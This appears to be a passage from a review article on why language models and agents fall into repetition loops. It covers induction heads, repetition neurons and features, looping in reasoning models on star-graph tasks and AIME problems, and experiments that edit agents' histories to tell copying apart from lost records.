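Switching off equal numbers of random heads and neurons had almost no effect. Three per cent of the model's 1,024 heads is about 31, but in one passage Doan and colleagues say the collapse came after switching off three heads, so it's unclear how concentrated this ability is.

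They interpret the results as a cascade in which induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the repetition. The last row of the table fits this less well than they suggest. If the neurons received the signal only from those heads, silencing both would do no more harm than silencing the heads alone. It did more harm, which suggests that there are other routes; for example, some of the remaining heads may also activate the neurons.

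To study loops in generated text, the researchers took 100 greedy outputs that contained repetition and intervened at the point where it began. Removing the top 3 per cent of induction heads cut repetition sharply, but removing more brought some of it back, and removing random heads also reduced it somewhat. Silencing the last-layer neurons reduced repetition by up to 40 per cent.

Doan and colleagues recommend silencing the middle-layer neurons instead, since this also reduced repetition and barely affected the classification tasks. In translation from three languages into English, silencing them lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by less than one point, while silencing the last-layer neurons lowered it by 3.6 to 12 points. The components that detect a pattern and those that reproduce it apparently overlap only in part, but enough that most ways of stopping a loop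 make the model worse at something else.

### Features that raise or lower repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to an activation x:

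x′ = x + λd

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method to look for features that cause repetition in three models. They raised each feature in selected layers separately, let the model answer questions and scored how repetitive the answers were. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if it produced a score of at least 0.4. The table shows the average scores on questions that ask for lists, which invite repetition.

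| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features raised | Repetition features raised | Repetition features suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The large increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had chosen features that made the output repetitive when raised, and the "other features" had failed the same test. Many of the features they found more than once were related to names, times or mathematics. A model forced to write about names may repeat itself for that reason alone, even if the feature plays no part in ordinary loops.

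Suppressing the features is the better test, because the researchers did not select them for that effect. Suppression nearly halved GPT-2 small's score on list questions but changed it little on ordinary questions, where there was less repetition to remove. In a separate comparison of remedies on the same list questions, sampling from only the most probable tokens lowered GPT-2's score to 0.13, the same score as suppressing the features.

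### The same loop from two different starts

All these experiments assume that some components work the same way whenever a text repeats. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested this assumption by making a model produce the same loop from two different starting points.

Mahaut and Franzon took 16,000 sentences from a standard training corpus, cut each to its first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue it with greedy decoding. The model fell into repetition in 82 per cent of cases. These loops are spontaneous, since nothing in the prompt called for them. For the second condition, the researchers wrote the phrase from each spontaneous loop twice, without the original opening, as a new prompt. The model continued every one of these prompts with the same phrase. Each spontaneous loop is therefore paired with a prompted loop that repeats the same words, so any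 difference inside the network can't come from the words themselves.

Mahaut and Franzon first found that in spontaneous loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the beginning. In prompted loops, the probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second copy, after which the two conditions became more alike. Some of this gap comes from the experiment's design. Mahaut and Franzon kept only openings from which greedy decoding led to the phrase, so the phrase was bound to be fairly probable there. In the prompted condition, no earlier text made the first copy of the phrase likely.

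The second difference was in the attention heads. The researchers estimated how much each head's output favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely alternative.

- In prompted loops, most heads contributed almost nothing. A few strongly favoured the loop, and some pushed against it, more strongly with each copy.
- In spontaneous loops, many heads favoured the loop to varying degrees, and none pushed strongly against it.
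- Two heads were active in both conditions. In spontaneous loops, they reached their peak only at the second copy. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that by then the model's own output has become a repetitive prompt and activates the copying machinery.

On this account, the two mechanisms can act one after the other in a single loop. Broad influences from the preceding text lead the model to produce the phrase, and copying takes over once the context contains a couple of copies. That would also fit the unlikelihood-trained model from the previous section, which hardly ever looped but still showed the self-reinforcement effect.

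The evidence for two mechanisms is only correlational, however, because Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any heads off. The spontaneous condition also includes the original opening, so some heads may have been responding to its subject matter rather than taking part in a separate repetition mechanism. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the same two heads dominated both conditions. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's pattern looked similar to Pythia-1.4B's, but the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision and trust those results less.

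They also replaced greedy decoding with nucleus sampling. In their results, prompted loops with several copies in the context continued in nearly the same words, while spontaneous loops varied more. But in their discussion, they write that sampling tends to change the words of a prompted loop while the repetition continues. These statements conflict, so how a loop responds to sampling is not yet a dependable sign of how it began.

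### What this means for single-cause explanations

Induction heads alone can't explain how every loop begins. They need earlier text to copy, but in a spontaneous loop the model already assigns the phrase a high probability before there is a complete copy of it. They better explain why a loop continues, though the simple calculation with growing attention doesn't fully account for that either. In spontaneous loops, the contribution of both shared heads declined after the second copy, while the probability of the repeated tokens kept rising. Something else must be causing that rise, and repetition neurons are one candidate.

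Wang and colleagues (2025) give induction heads a larger role. They argue that in the "repetition curse", these heads come to dominate the output and crowd out other heads' contributions, and they propose scaling the induction heads down. This account fits prompted loops, in which a few heads produce most of the repetition, better than the early part of spontaneous ones. In their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite this work but conclude that persistent loops probably arise from heads, neurons and features acting together rather than from a single faulty component.

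Another explanation is that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain how to continue. This could still be true even though models assign high probabilities to the repeated phrase in spontaneous loops. Mahaut and Franzon measured confidence once the model was producing the phrase, and the model may have been uncertain just before, when several continuations were still open.

Most of these findings come from small open models, because researchers need access to a model's internals to intervene on them. The largest model Doan and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that much less is known about the mechanisms in reasoning models and in models that handle images.

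The experiments also concentrate on exact copies, whereas real loops often change a number or a word each time. A strict induction head handles these loops less well because a changed word breaks the match. Protein sequences contain both exact repeats and repeats with mutations, and *Induction Meets Biology* found that in models trained on them, the mechanism for approximate repeats also handles exact ones. If language models work similarly, the circuit for A B C A B could be a special case of a mechanism that also handles approximate repeats.

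None of the experiments described here involved an agent. The search log from the first section could be a prompted loop, because by step 3 the context already contains the same call twice. But the context also contains a goal and two error messages, so the model may be repeating the call for some reason other than copying. Switching off induction heads just before the third call would directly test whether the agent is copying, provided the model could still write a valid tool call without them.

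## Why do reasoning models loop, and is self-reinforcement the cause?

Larger models and better instruction data had made loops less common in ordinary chat models, but loops returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that a key cause is imperfect learning, meaning that the model gives some steps the wrong probability. On their account, self-reinforcement begins later and makes a loop harder to leave.

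### Looping on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. They collected 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens for each combination of model, problem and temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

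Several of these models were distilled, meaning that developers trained a "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher" model. QwQ-32B was the teacher for both OpenThinker3 models.

| Model | Responses that loop under greedy decoding |
| --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
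| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

If the definition had required only ten copies of a 10-gram, QwQ-32B's figure would have been 49 per cent. But when the researchers read the responses that only this looser rule caught, nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same formula.

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose. Most also looped more on hard problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13 per cent of those to the 20 easiest. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning family, which looped more on easy problems. These models often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to give it, in sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text."

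If a student had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher does. The gap between 30 and 4 per cent therefore shows that the student learned something wrong. The error could still be small, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. A student whose probabilities are within a few percentage points of its teacher's everywhere could still loop if the wrong token is slightly ahead at a point it keeps returning to. Pipis and colleagues describe one mechanism with large errors and another with small ones.

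### A hard step forward and an easy step back

One loop occurred on a problem about pairing the letters A to L into six two-letter words. The smallest OpenThinker3 model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then restated, in different phrasings, that each word's letters are in alphabetical order, and finally repeated nearly the same sentence until it ran out of tokens. The researchers cut the text just before this final repetition began and had both student and teacher continue from there with greedy decoding. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none.

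They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check whether each contained an insight that would advance the solution. It found one in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's, which suggests that progress from that text was possible but the student rarely made it.

A short piece of mathematics in the paper, Proposition 3.1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the training examples contain n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step, a₁ to aₙ. The examples take the correct step with probability 1 − p. Otherwise they take an easy step a₀, such as restating a known fact, which is the same in every situation. Now suppose the learner can't tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them, q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the others, and its average training loss is

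−p · log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) · Σᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when each probability equals the overall frequency of that step in the data, so q₀ = p and every other qᵢ = (1 − p) / n.

With p = 0.3 and five situations, the easy step gets 0.3 and each of the five other steps gets 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The learner still gives a total of 0.7 to moving forward, as the examples do. But greedy decoding picks the most likely single step, which is the easy one. At p = 0.3, this happens whenever there are at least three forward steps that the learner can't tell apart. If the easy step leads back to a similar point, the learner makes the same choice again.

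Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", which may mislead readers who know the term from economics. There, a risk-averse person prefers a certain 50 pounds to a coin toss for 100 pounds or nothing, which is a preference about outcomes and how much they vary. The learner in the proposition attaches no value to any outcome. It would step back just as readily if that were the riskier move, provided the move was common in the training data and easy to learn.

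### The star-graph task

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find a path through a graph, adapting a task that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. The start node leads to a root with five branches, each four steps long. The model reads a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, which is the end of one branch. It then has to write a walk from the start to the goal.

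Most of this is easy, since every node except the root has only one way forward and the model can look it up in the list. At the root, the model has to work out which of the five branches ends at the goal. Models of this kind generally fail to learn that and spread probability about evenly over the branches.

In the training walks, each move went toward the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner would therefore go straight to the goal under greedy decoding, but the trained model, with about 85 million parameters, often went back and forth between start and root. It reached the goal in only 5.48 per cent of the test graphs, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent. On graphs with branches only two steps long, where the choice at the root is easier to learn, the same kind of model did not loop.

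Smaller models looped even on the easier graphs. Under greedy decoding, a two-layer model went from the root back to the start about 10 times per graph and a one-layer model about 53 times, while the full twelve-layer model never did. This fits the finding that small reasoning models loop more than large ones.

The researchers have since corrected the paper. In the first version, the filler tokens that bring training texts to equal length were mistakenly left visible to the small models. Retraining changed some details, but both mechanisms remained. The error did not affect the results on existing reasoning models.

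### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

To study the second mechanism, Pipis and colleagues removed the hard choice. Each training walk now followed a random branch to its end and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. The model no longer has to work out which branch to take at the root, and should give each one a probability of 0.2.

The trained model came close, with errors of around 0.05, but it still looped under greedy decoding. On average, it entered its most-visited branch 11.84 times, and it found the goal in only 44.43 per cent of the graphs. The errors mostly favoured the same branches at each visit. If they had varied between visits, greedy decoding would have picked branches more or less at random and usually found the goal before long.

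One possible cause of looping is copying, since a branch the model has chosen stays in its context and could make it more likely to choose that branch again. To test this, the researchers compared how the model ranked the branches at consecutive visits to the root. The first-ranked option was the same in 80.46 per cent of cases and the second-ranked in 60.29 per cent. Both figures would have been around 20 per cent if the model had ranked the branches at random each time. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option, so copying the latest choice can't explain why that option stays in second place.

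This argument has a small gap, because an option that ranks second now may have ranked first at an earlier visit, so the context could still contain it as a past choice. But the probability of the most-visited branch stayed near 0.21 on average, no matter how often the walk returned to it, which largely closes the gap. These loops therefore persisted with little or no self-reinforcement. The errors were probably stable because the list of connections, which makes up much of the context, is the same at every visit.

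The two mechanisms can also combine, which can make a failed branch the most likely next choice. In another experiment, the graph had ten branches. The training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Suppose a model can't tell the branches apart, but can recognise one it has already tried without success. Its best prediction is then 0.125 for that branch, with the remaining 0.875 split evenly among the other nine, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the branch that has just failed. The researchers propose that this is why the trained model entered its most-visited branch 16.89 times on average.

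Pipis and colleagues found something similar in real reasoning when the small OpenThinker3 model tried to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once. The model made a mistake that implied a last digit of zero, noticed the contradiction, started again, and then repeated the mistake several more times. The researchers are cautious about the comparison because the steps in real reasoning don't divide neatly into a few options with known probabilities. OpenThinker3 was also much worse than its teacher at finding the way out, so the example isn't a pure case of small errors.

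### Self-reinforcement as a catalyst

Pipis and colleagues plotted the model's confidence during two real loops. Its top probability looked normal at first, then rose toward 1 as the repetition continued. They call this rise in confidence a catalyst, meaning that it strengthens a loop that has already begun for some other reason.

Changing one training example in a thousand to a walk that only goes back and forth between the start and the root reproduced the rise in the star-graph task. The probability of stepping back then climbed toward 1 as a loop went on. Without these examples, it stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

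Even a perfect learner would become more confident in this way. One round from start to root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary training walk and 1 in one of the added walks. Each round therefore multiplies the odds that the text is an endless loop by 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. The odds begin at about 1 in 1,000, so the probability is only 10 per cent after three rounds but 92 per cent after six. From then on, the best prediction is almost always another step back. A few endless loops in the training data can thus produce self-reinforcement even in a model that has learned everything correctly.

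The added examples made existing loops much worse. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns from root to start rose from 6.16 to 33.52. In a version of the task where the model didn't already loop, adding similar examples didn't make it loop.

So self-reinforcement isn't necessary for a loop, at least in these small models, but it may still cause much of the looping in practice. Pipis and colleagues did not remove it from a real reasoning model, so their work doesn't show how many loops would end early without it. In an older model, removing self-reinforcement with DITTO reduced repetition.

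The text generated so far can cause a model to enter a loop it would otherwise have avoided. In the divisibility problem, the student eventually got past its contradiction but then kept listing the same few sums. The teacher fixed the mistake in all five greedy attempts when it continued from the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five when it had to continue from the start of the later loop.

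### What raising the temperature does

The numbers from Proposition 3.1 show why temperature helps. The table applies the temperature formula to a learner that gives the step back a probability of 0.3 and each of five forward steps a probability of 0.14. Only one of the forward steps is correct.

| Temperature | Step back | All forward steps together | Correct forward step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
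| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

At a temperature of 1, the model usually leaves the root, so the loop disappears. But it takes the correct step only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the training walks. No temperature can raise this above one in six, because raising the temperature can at most make all six options equally likely.

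The same limit appeared in the trained models. In a version of the hard task where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the model at a temperature of 1 reached the goal in about 72 per cent of cases and needed 67.4 tokens on average, while a perfect learner needed 24.6. The higher temperature had removed most of the looping, but the model still wandered because it hadn't learned which branch to take. In the task with small errors, by contrast, raising the temperature to 1 effectively fixed the problem, as the model needed 29.56 tokens and the perfect learner 29.92.

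Real reasoning models look more like the first case. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students hardly looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

A low temperature also makes nucleus sampling more likely to exclude every token that would end a loop. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculated that applying a temperature of 0.7 before nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 lowers the probability at which a repeated token becomes the only choice from 0.9 to about 0.82. They also tested eleven open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on passages repeated up to 200 times. For between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, nucleus sampling left no tokens that would end the loop during the last ten repetitions.

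Penalties for repeated text can help a model leave a loop, but they don't teach it what to do next. In Chen and Wang's tests, DRY, a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. A penalty based on how often a continuation had already occurred preserved accuracy, and only 1 of 1,800 structured texts ran to the length limit. Both penalties depend on exact matches, so they would do little against a model that keeps making the same point in new words.

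### Training on walks that avoid old branches

Pipis and colleagues had more success by changing the training examples. In the task with small errors, they lowered the probability of every branch the walk had already entered by 0.1 and divided the probability they had removed among the untried branches. After one failed attempt, for example, the branch already tried had a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four had 0.225. Under greedy decoding, a model trained on these walks never entered a branch twice and found the goal every time.

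This worked because the gap between old and new branches was larger than the model's errors, and the model had exact information about which branches it had tried. In a mathematical argument, it would have to recognise when two differently worded attempts are the same. Some steps, such as checking a sum, are also worth repeating. Pipis and colleagues also suggest adding brief hints where a teacher model's text is hard for a student model, but they haven't tested this.

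### Getting stuck before repeating

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in existing models and placed more weight on self-reinforcement as a cause. They built a benchmark, LoopBench, from 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division to many decimal places, logic puzzles and paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, in which the model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

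Numerical loops were common in all kinds of models, and some persisted at a temperature of 1. Statement loops stayed under 3 per cent in models without reasoning training but reached 44.86 per cent in one reasoning model. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5 to 7 per cent of the tasks, almost always repeating digits.

Duan and colleagues saw no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But their figures look different when the two kinds of loop are separated within each model family:

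| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 17.14% | 44.86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 19.14% | 37.14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 14.00% | 36.00% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 21.99% | 5.43% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.43% | 4.29% |

In both families, larger models produced statement loops less often, but numerical loops showed no such trend. The loops that Pipis and colleagues describe in competition problems are mainly repeated statements, so the two studies' findings may be more consistent than they appear. The table also shows that family matters more than size, since the largest R1-Distill-Qwen model produced statement loops more than three times as often as the smallest Qwen3 model.

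According to Duan and colleagues, statement loops begin at an impasse, where the model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent, and the model pays more attention to earlier instances of them. This fits the first mechanism of Pipis and colleagues, since a model can take an easy step back when the way forward is hard to find. But that doesn't cover every case, because some paradoxes have no solution and the step the model misses is to say so and stop.

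Duan and colleagues also found that ideas start to repeat before words do. They sorted a model's sentences into 200 groups by the model's internal activity as it wrote them. In a typical statement loop, the model cycled through the same few groups while the wording still varied. A detector based on this internal activity caught 76 per cent of statement loops in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B before the exact repetition began, on average 49 sentences ahead. It raised a false alarm in 28 per cent of responses without a loop, so the warning sign also appears in reasoning that recovers.

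Exact copying can't have started a loop whose sentences still differ. A looser kind of self-reinforcement might have, if writing down an idea makes the model more likely to repeat it in different words. Duan and colleagues didn't test this by intervening. Their evidence is that "But" and "Wait" surge before the loop, but the surge and the loop could both result from the model being stuck.

They explain the persistence of loops by the model's attention, which goes mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of copies, the copies receive more and more attention, which makes the next copy still more likely. This is close to the catalyst that Pipis and colleagues describe. Numerical loops may also begin this way, because a calculation can correctly produce a long row of zeros, which the model can then continue as it would a loop.

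### What developers advise

Developers of reasoning models have mostly dealt with looping by recommending a higher temperature. Pipis and colleagues cite the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as examples. Google warns against temperatures below 1.0 for Gemini 3, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks, which fits the finding that hard problems cause more loops.

More recently, some developers have stopped letting users control sampling settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature and the settings for discarding unlikely tokens, and Google plans to have future models return an error when a request includes any of them. Penalties for repeated tokens already cause an error, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* notes that Anthropic removed control over temperature and token selection in Claude Opus 4.7. Neither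 document gives looping as the reason.

Google also claims that Gemini 3.6 Flash "reduces execution loop spiraling" compared with its predecessor, but gives no figure. *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum about an earlier model, describes endless reasoning loops in 3 to 5 per cent of requests when the users sent more than 100 at once. This single complaint is unverified, and it's unclear why sending many requests together would matter.

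### Returning to a step without preferring it

In the second star-graph task, a looping walk goes from the start to the root, along a branch to its end, and back to the start. The model returns to an earlier state without taking the same step twice in a row, and self-reinforcement may contribute little to this. A log of the walk would look more like the backup log from the first section, in which an agent kept changing its compression setting, than like the ferry log, which repeated a sentence.

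The model does not rank looping above reaching the goal. At the root, it gives all five branches nearly the same probability, and a small, stable error determines which one it takes. In the first task, it gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, and it goes back only because that 0.7 is split among five options, each less likely than going back.

If someone merged those five branches into a single option called "go on", the learner in Proposition 3.1 would give it a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would take it. An agent that preferred the start to everything beyond the root would still turn back. If we defined a preference as whatever greedy decoding picks, the looping model would count as preferring to go back, but merging the options or raising the temperature would remove that preference without changing the model.

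## Which repeated actions of agents are copying, and which have another cause?

A language-model agent may repeat an action because earlier copies of it are in the context, because the context no longer shows that the agent took it, or because the agent finds no better action. To tell these causes apart, researchers can edit the log and see whether the model chooses differently. Removing the earlier copies of an action should make it less likely if the agent is copying, but even more likely if the agent has lost track of what it did. Experiments have found both results, in different models and situations.

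### Adding copies to the history

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested copying with a bandit problem, in which an agent presses one of ten buttons at each step and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Each button gives a random reward around an average that the agent doesn't know. The researchers generated histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times and then let one of Google's Gemma 2 models, from 2024, choose the next button.

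The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even if that button gave low rewards, and became more certain as the copies accumulated. The model with 27 billion parameters chose it 14 per cent of the time, close to the 10 per cent expected from random choice, and became less certain with more copies. Schmied and colleagues call the small model's tendency frequency bias. This is clearly history copying, because the rewards were in the context and the small model chose the frequent button regardless of them.

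The larger model also repeated itself, but for another reason. It mostly chose the button with the best rewards so far, and when it played 50 rounds on its own, it tried only about 65 per cent of the buttons. A log of this behaviour would show the same button many times in a row, much like a log from the small model. The difference only appears when the most frequent button isn't the best one, which is why the researchers had to construct the histories themselves. (Neither case is an action loop in the strict sense, since every press brings a new random reward.)

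The models' choices did not reliably follow their written reasoning either. The reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but even then, the models chose the option that had looked best so far in 64 per cent of their actions.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, still depends heavily on its own earlier output, at least with its thinking mode off. So despite the gap between 2 and 27 billion parameters, not all newer and larger models have stopped copying. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and began each reply with the number of records so far. Around step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later.

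In another 20 runs, each later message began with a reminder of the correct count. The model returned to the right number in every run, usually after one step. So it relied on its history only until it had better information, whereas the small Gemma model had better information all along and didn't use it. A person keeping such a ledger would probably also add one to the last figure rather than recount a hundred lines.

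### Past mistakes and long histories

Agents can also pick up a pattern from their history without repeating any particular action. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

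Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It persisted in larger models, including those with more than 200 billion parameters. Since the right answer changes from turn to turn, the model can't simply have been repeating an old answer. It seems to have continued the pattern of the earlier text by making more errors.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the text. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier thinking was no longer in the context and their new thinking didn't refer to earlier answers. The second would be less encouraging for agents, because an agent searching for a file needs to know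 where it has already looked, so it can't protect itself by ignoring its history.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of showing agents their history on eight tasks, including a maze, a web shop and a simulated household. The agents saw the full history, only the last six rounds, or a history that grew to 12 rounds and was then cut back to one.

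| Model | Average score, full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

In the maze, Qwen3-8B scored 39.0 with the full history and 83.0 when the history was cleared periodically. Wan and colleagues attribute such differences to "conversational inertia", a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies. They support this with attention measurements showing, for example, that when the model writes the fifth token of a reply, it attends strongly to tokens around the fifth position of its earlier replies. This pattern would help a model reproduce an old reply token by token, much as induction heads do.

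However, Wan and colleagues measured scores and attention, not how often the agents repeated an action. A long history could also lower scores by drawing attention away from the instructions or by making the one observation that matters harder to find. GPT-4o-mini even scored higher with the full history than with clearing, both in the household (62.0 against 54.5) and in the web shop (45.5 against 39.8).

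### Taking the record away

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B repeated a call more often once the earlier call was gone from its context. If copying caused most action loops, an agent should repeat the call less often in that case.

The study mainly used CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. A step counted as a looping action if it exactly repeated an earlier call and its observation, however many steps back. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

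For the main test, the researchers reconstructed the context at 300 points where the agent was about to act. They kept the agent's most recent tool call and its result in one version of each context and removed both from the other. They then sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples when the context included the call and its result, and in 48.8 per cent when it did not.

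This makes sense because, without the record, the agent is in nearly the same position as before the call. If looking up a server was the sensible next step then, it still looks sensible.

A more detailed test separates the text of a call from the information in its result. It used 150 points where an agent had looped, and 80 points where an earlier identical call had returned something different, so trying again was reasonable. The table shows how often the model made the call in question.

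| What the context contained | Looping points | Reasonable retries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The history before the agent first made the call | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that it had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, with the note also giving the result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| The full history without that record | 53.3% | 64.8% |

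The note about the proposed call put the text of the call into the context, but the model was no more likely to make the call than before, so one copy had no visible copying effect. Adding the result to the note cut the rate of calls by more than half. In a related test, the researchers replaced the record with a statement of the returned value that didn't mention the call, and the model repeated the call about as rarely as with the original record (18.9 against 15.3 per cent). Repetition apparently fell because the answer was in the context.

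The last column shows that the model's choices also depended on what the record contained. When another attempt could bring something new, the model tried again about half the time, even with the full history in view. A model that simply avoided repeating its earlier actions would have avoided these attempts too.

These results seem to contradict Gumaan's finding that recording a failed call makes another attempt more likely. But Gumaan's models were much smaller, and frequency bias also appeared in a small model but not in a larger one. The type of record also differed. An agent doesn't need to repeat a successful call because it already has what it was looking for, but after an error message it still lacks this and so has a reason to choose something similar.

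### How agents lose their records

Many harnesses shorten an agent's history when it gets long. In the DeLoop experiments, the harness did this at 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced the rest with a summary written by the model. This raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 29.0 to 57.3 per cent. Summarising earlier, at 2,048 tokens, raised it to 64.7 per cent.

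Stronger models had the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1 per cent of the 139 tasks long enough to need a summary when it had its full history, and in 61.9 per cent when it had summaries. Including the shorter tasks lowers these rates to 21.3 and 34.3 per cent. The limit was only 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models. Commercial agents usually have far more room, so they should lose their records much later in a task.

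Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It looped in 44.0 per cent of tasks with the full history and 43.7 per cent with summaries, so missing records can explain few, if any, of its loops.

Chen and colleagues also tried a milder way of shortening the history, cutting it back to six rounds whenever it reached twelve. Qwen3-8B then looped in 37.0 per cent of tasks, more than with the full history, and solved 28.3 per cent instead of 31.7. Wan and colleagues had found that a similar treatment helped the same model a great deal. The drop in success could be chance, because the result with the shortened history comes from a single run of 300 tasks. But the tasks probably matter too. In a maze, an agent can often act on what it sees now, whereas in CodeGym it may have to remember what a call returned fifteen steps ago, so forgetting does more harm.

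### Loops with the record in view

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs with its full history, and missing records can't explain those loops. In 25.2 per cent of the summarised runs, the agent repeated at least one call that was still in its context word for word. In another 32.1 per cent, it repeated only calls that the harness had replaced with a summary.

Better summaries did not help much. The loop rate was 52.0 per cent when the summary listed every executed call and 62.7 per cent when it kept a ledger of actions already tried, against 57.3 per cent for ordinary summaries. So even the 32.1 per cent may include runs in which the summary mentioned the call and the agent repeated it anyway.

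Next, they added a blocker, a program that refuses to run a call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. This almost eliminated executed loops, which fell to 5.7 per cent of tasks. But the warning and the returned result did not stop the agent from proposing repeats, which it did in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent without the blocker. Both of these figures are for agents with summaries and include repeats that would have returned something new.

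The blocker also shows that the repeated calls didn't cause the agent's failures, since its success rate was 25.3 per cent with the blocker and 25.1 per cent without it. Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them (84.9 against 67.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and 47.6 against 11.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but hard tasks probably cause both the loops and the failures.

Token-level repetition loops probably do not explain most of these cases. If they were the main cause, more random sampling or a penalty on repeated tokens should have reduced the looping. Instead, the loop rate rose slightly, to 63.3 per cent when the temperature went from zero to 0.7 and to 65.7 per cent with a repetition penalty. Even so, the agent solved a few more tasks in both cases. It also took about two more steps per task, which gave it more opportunities to repeat itself.

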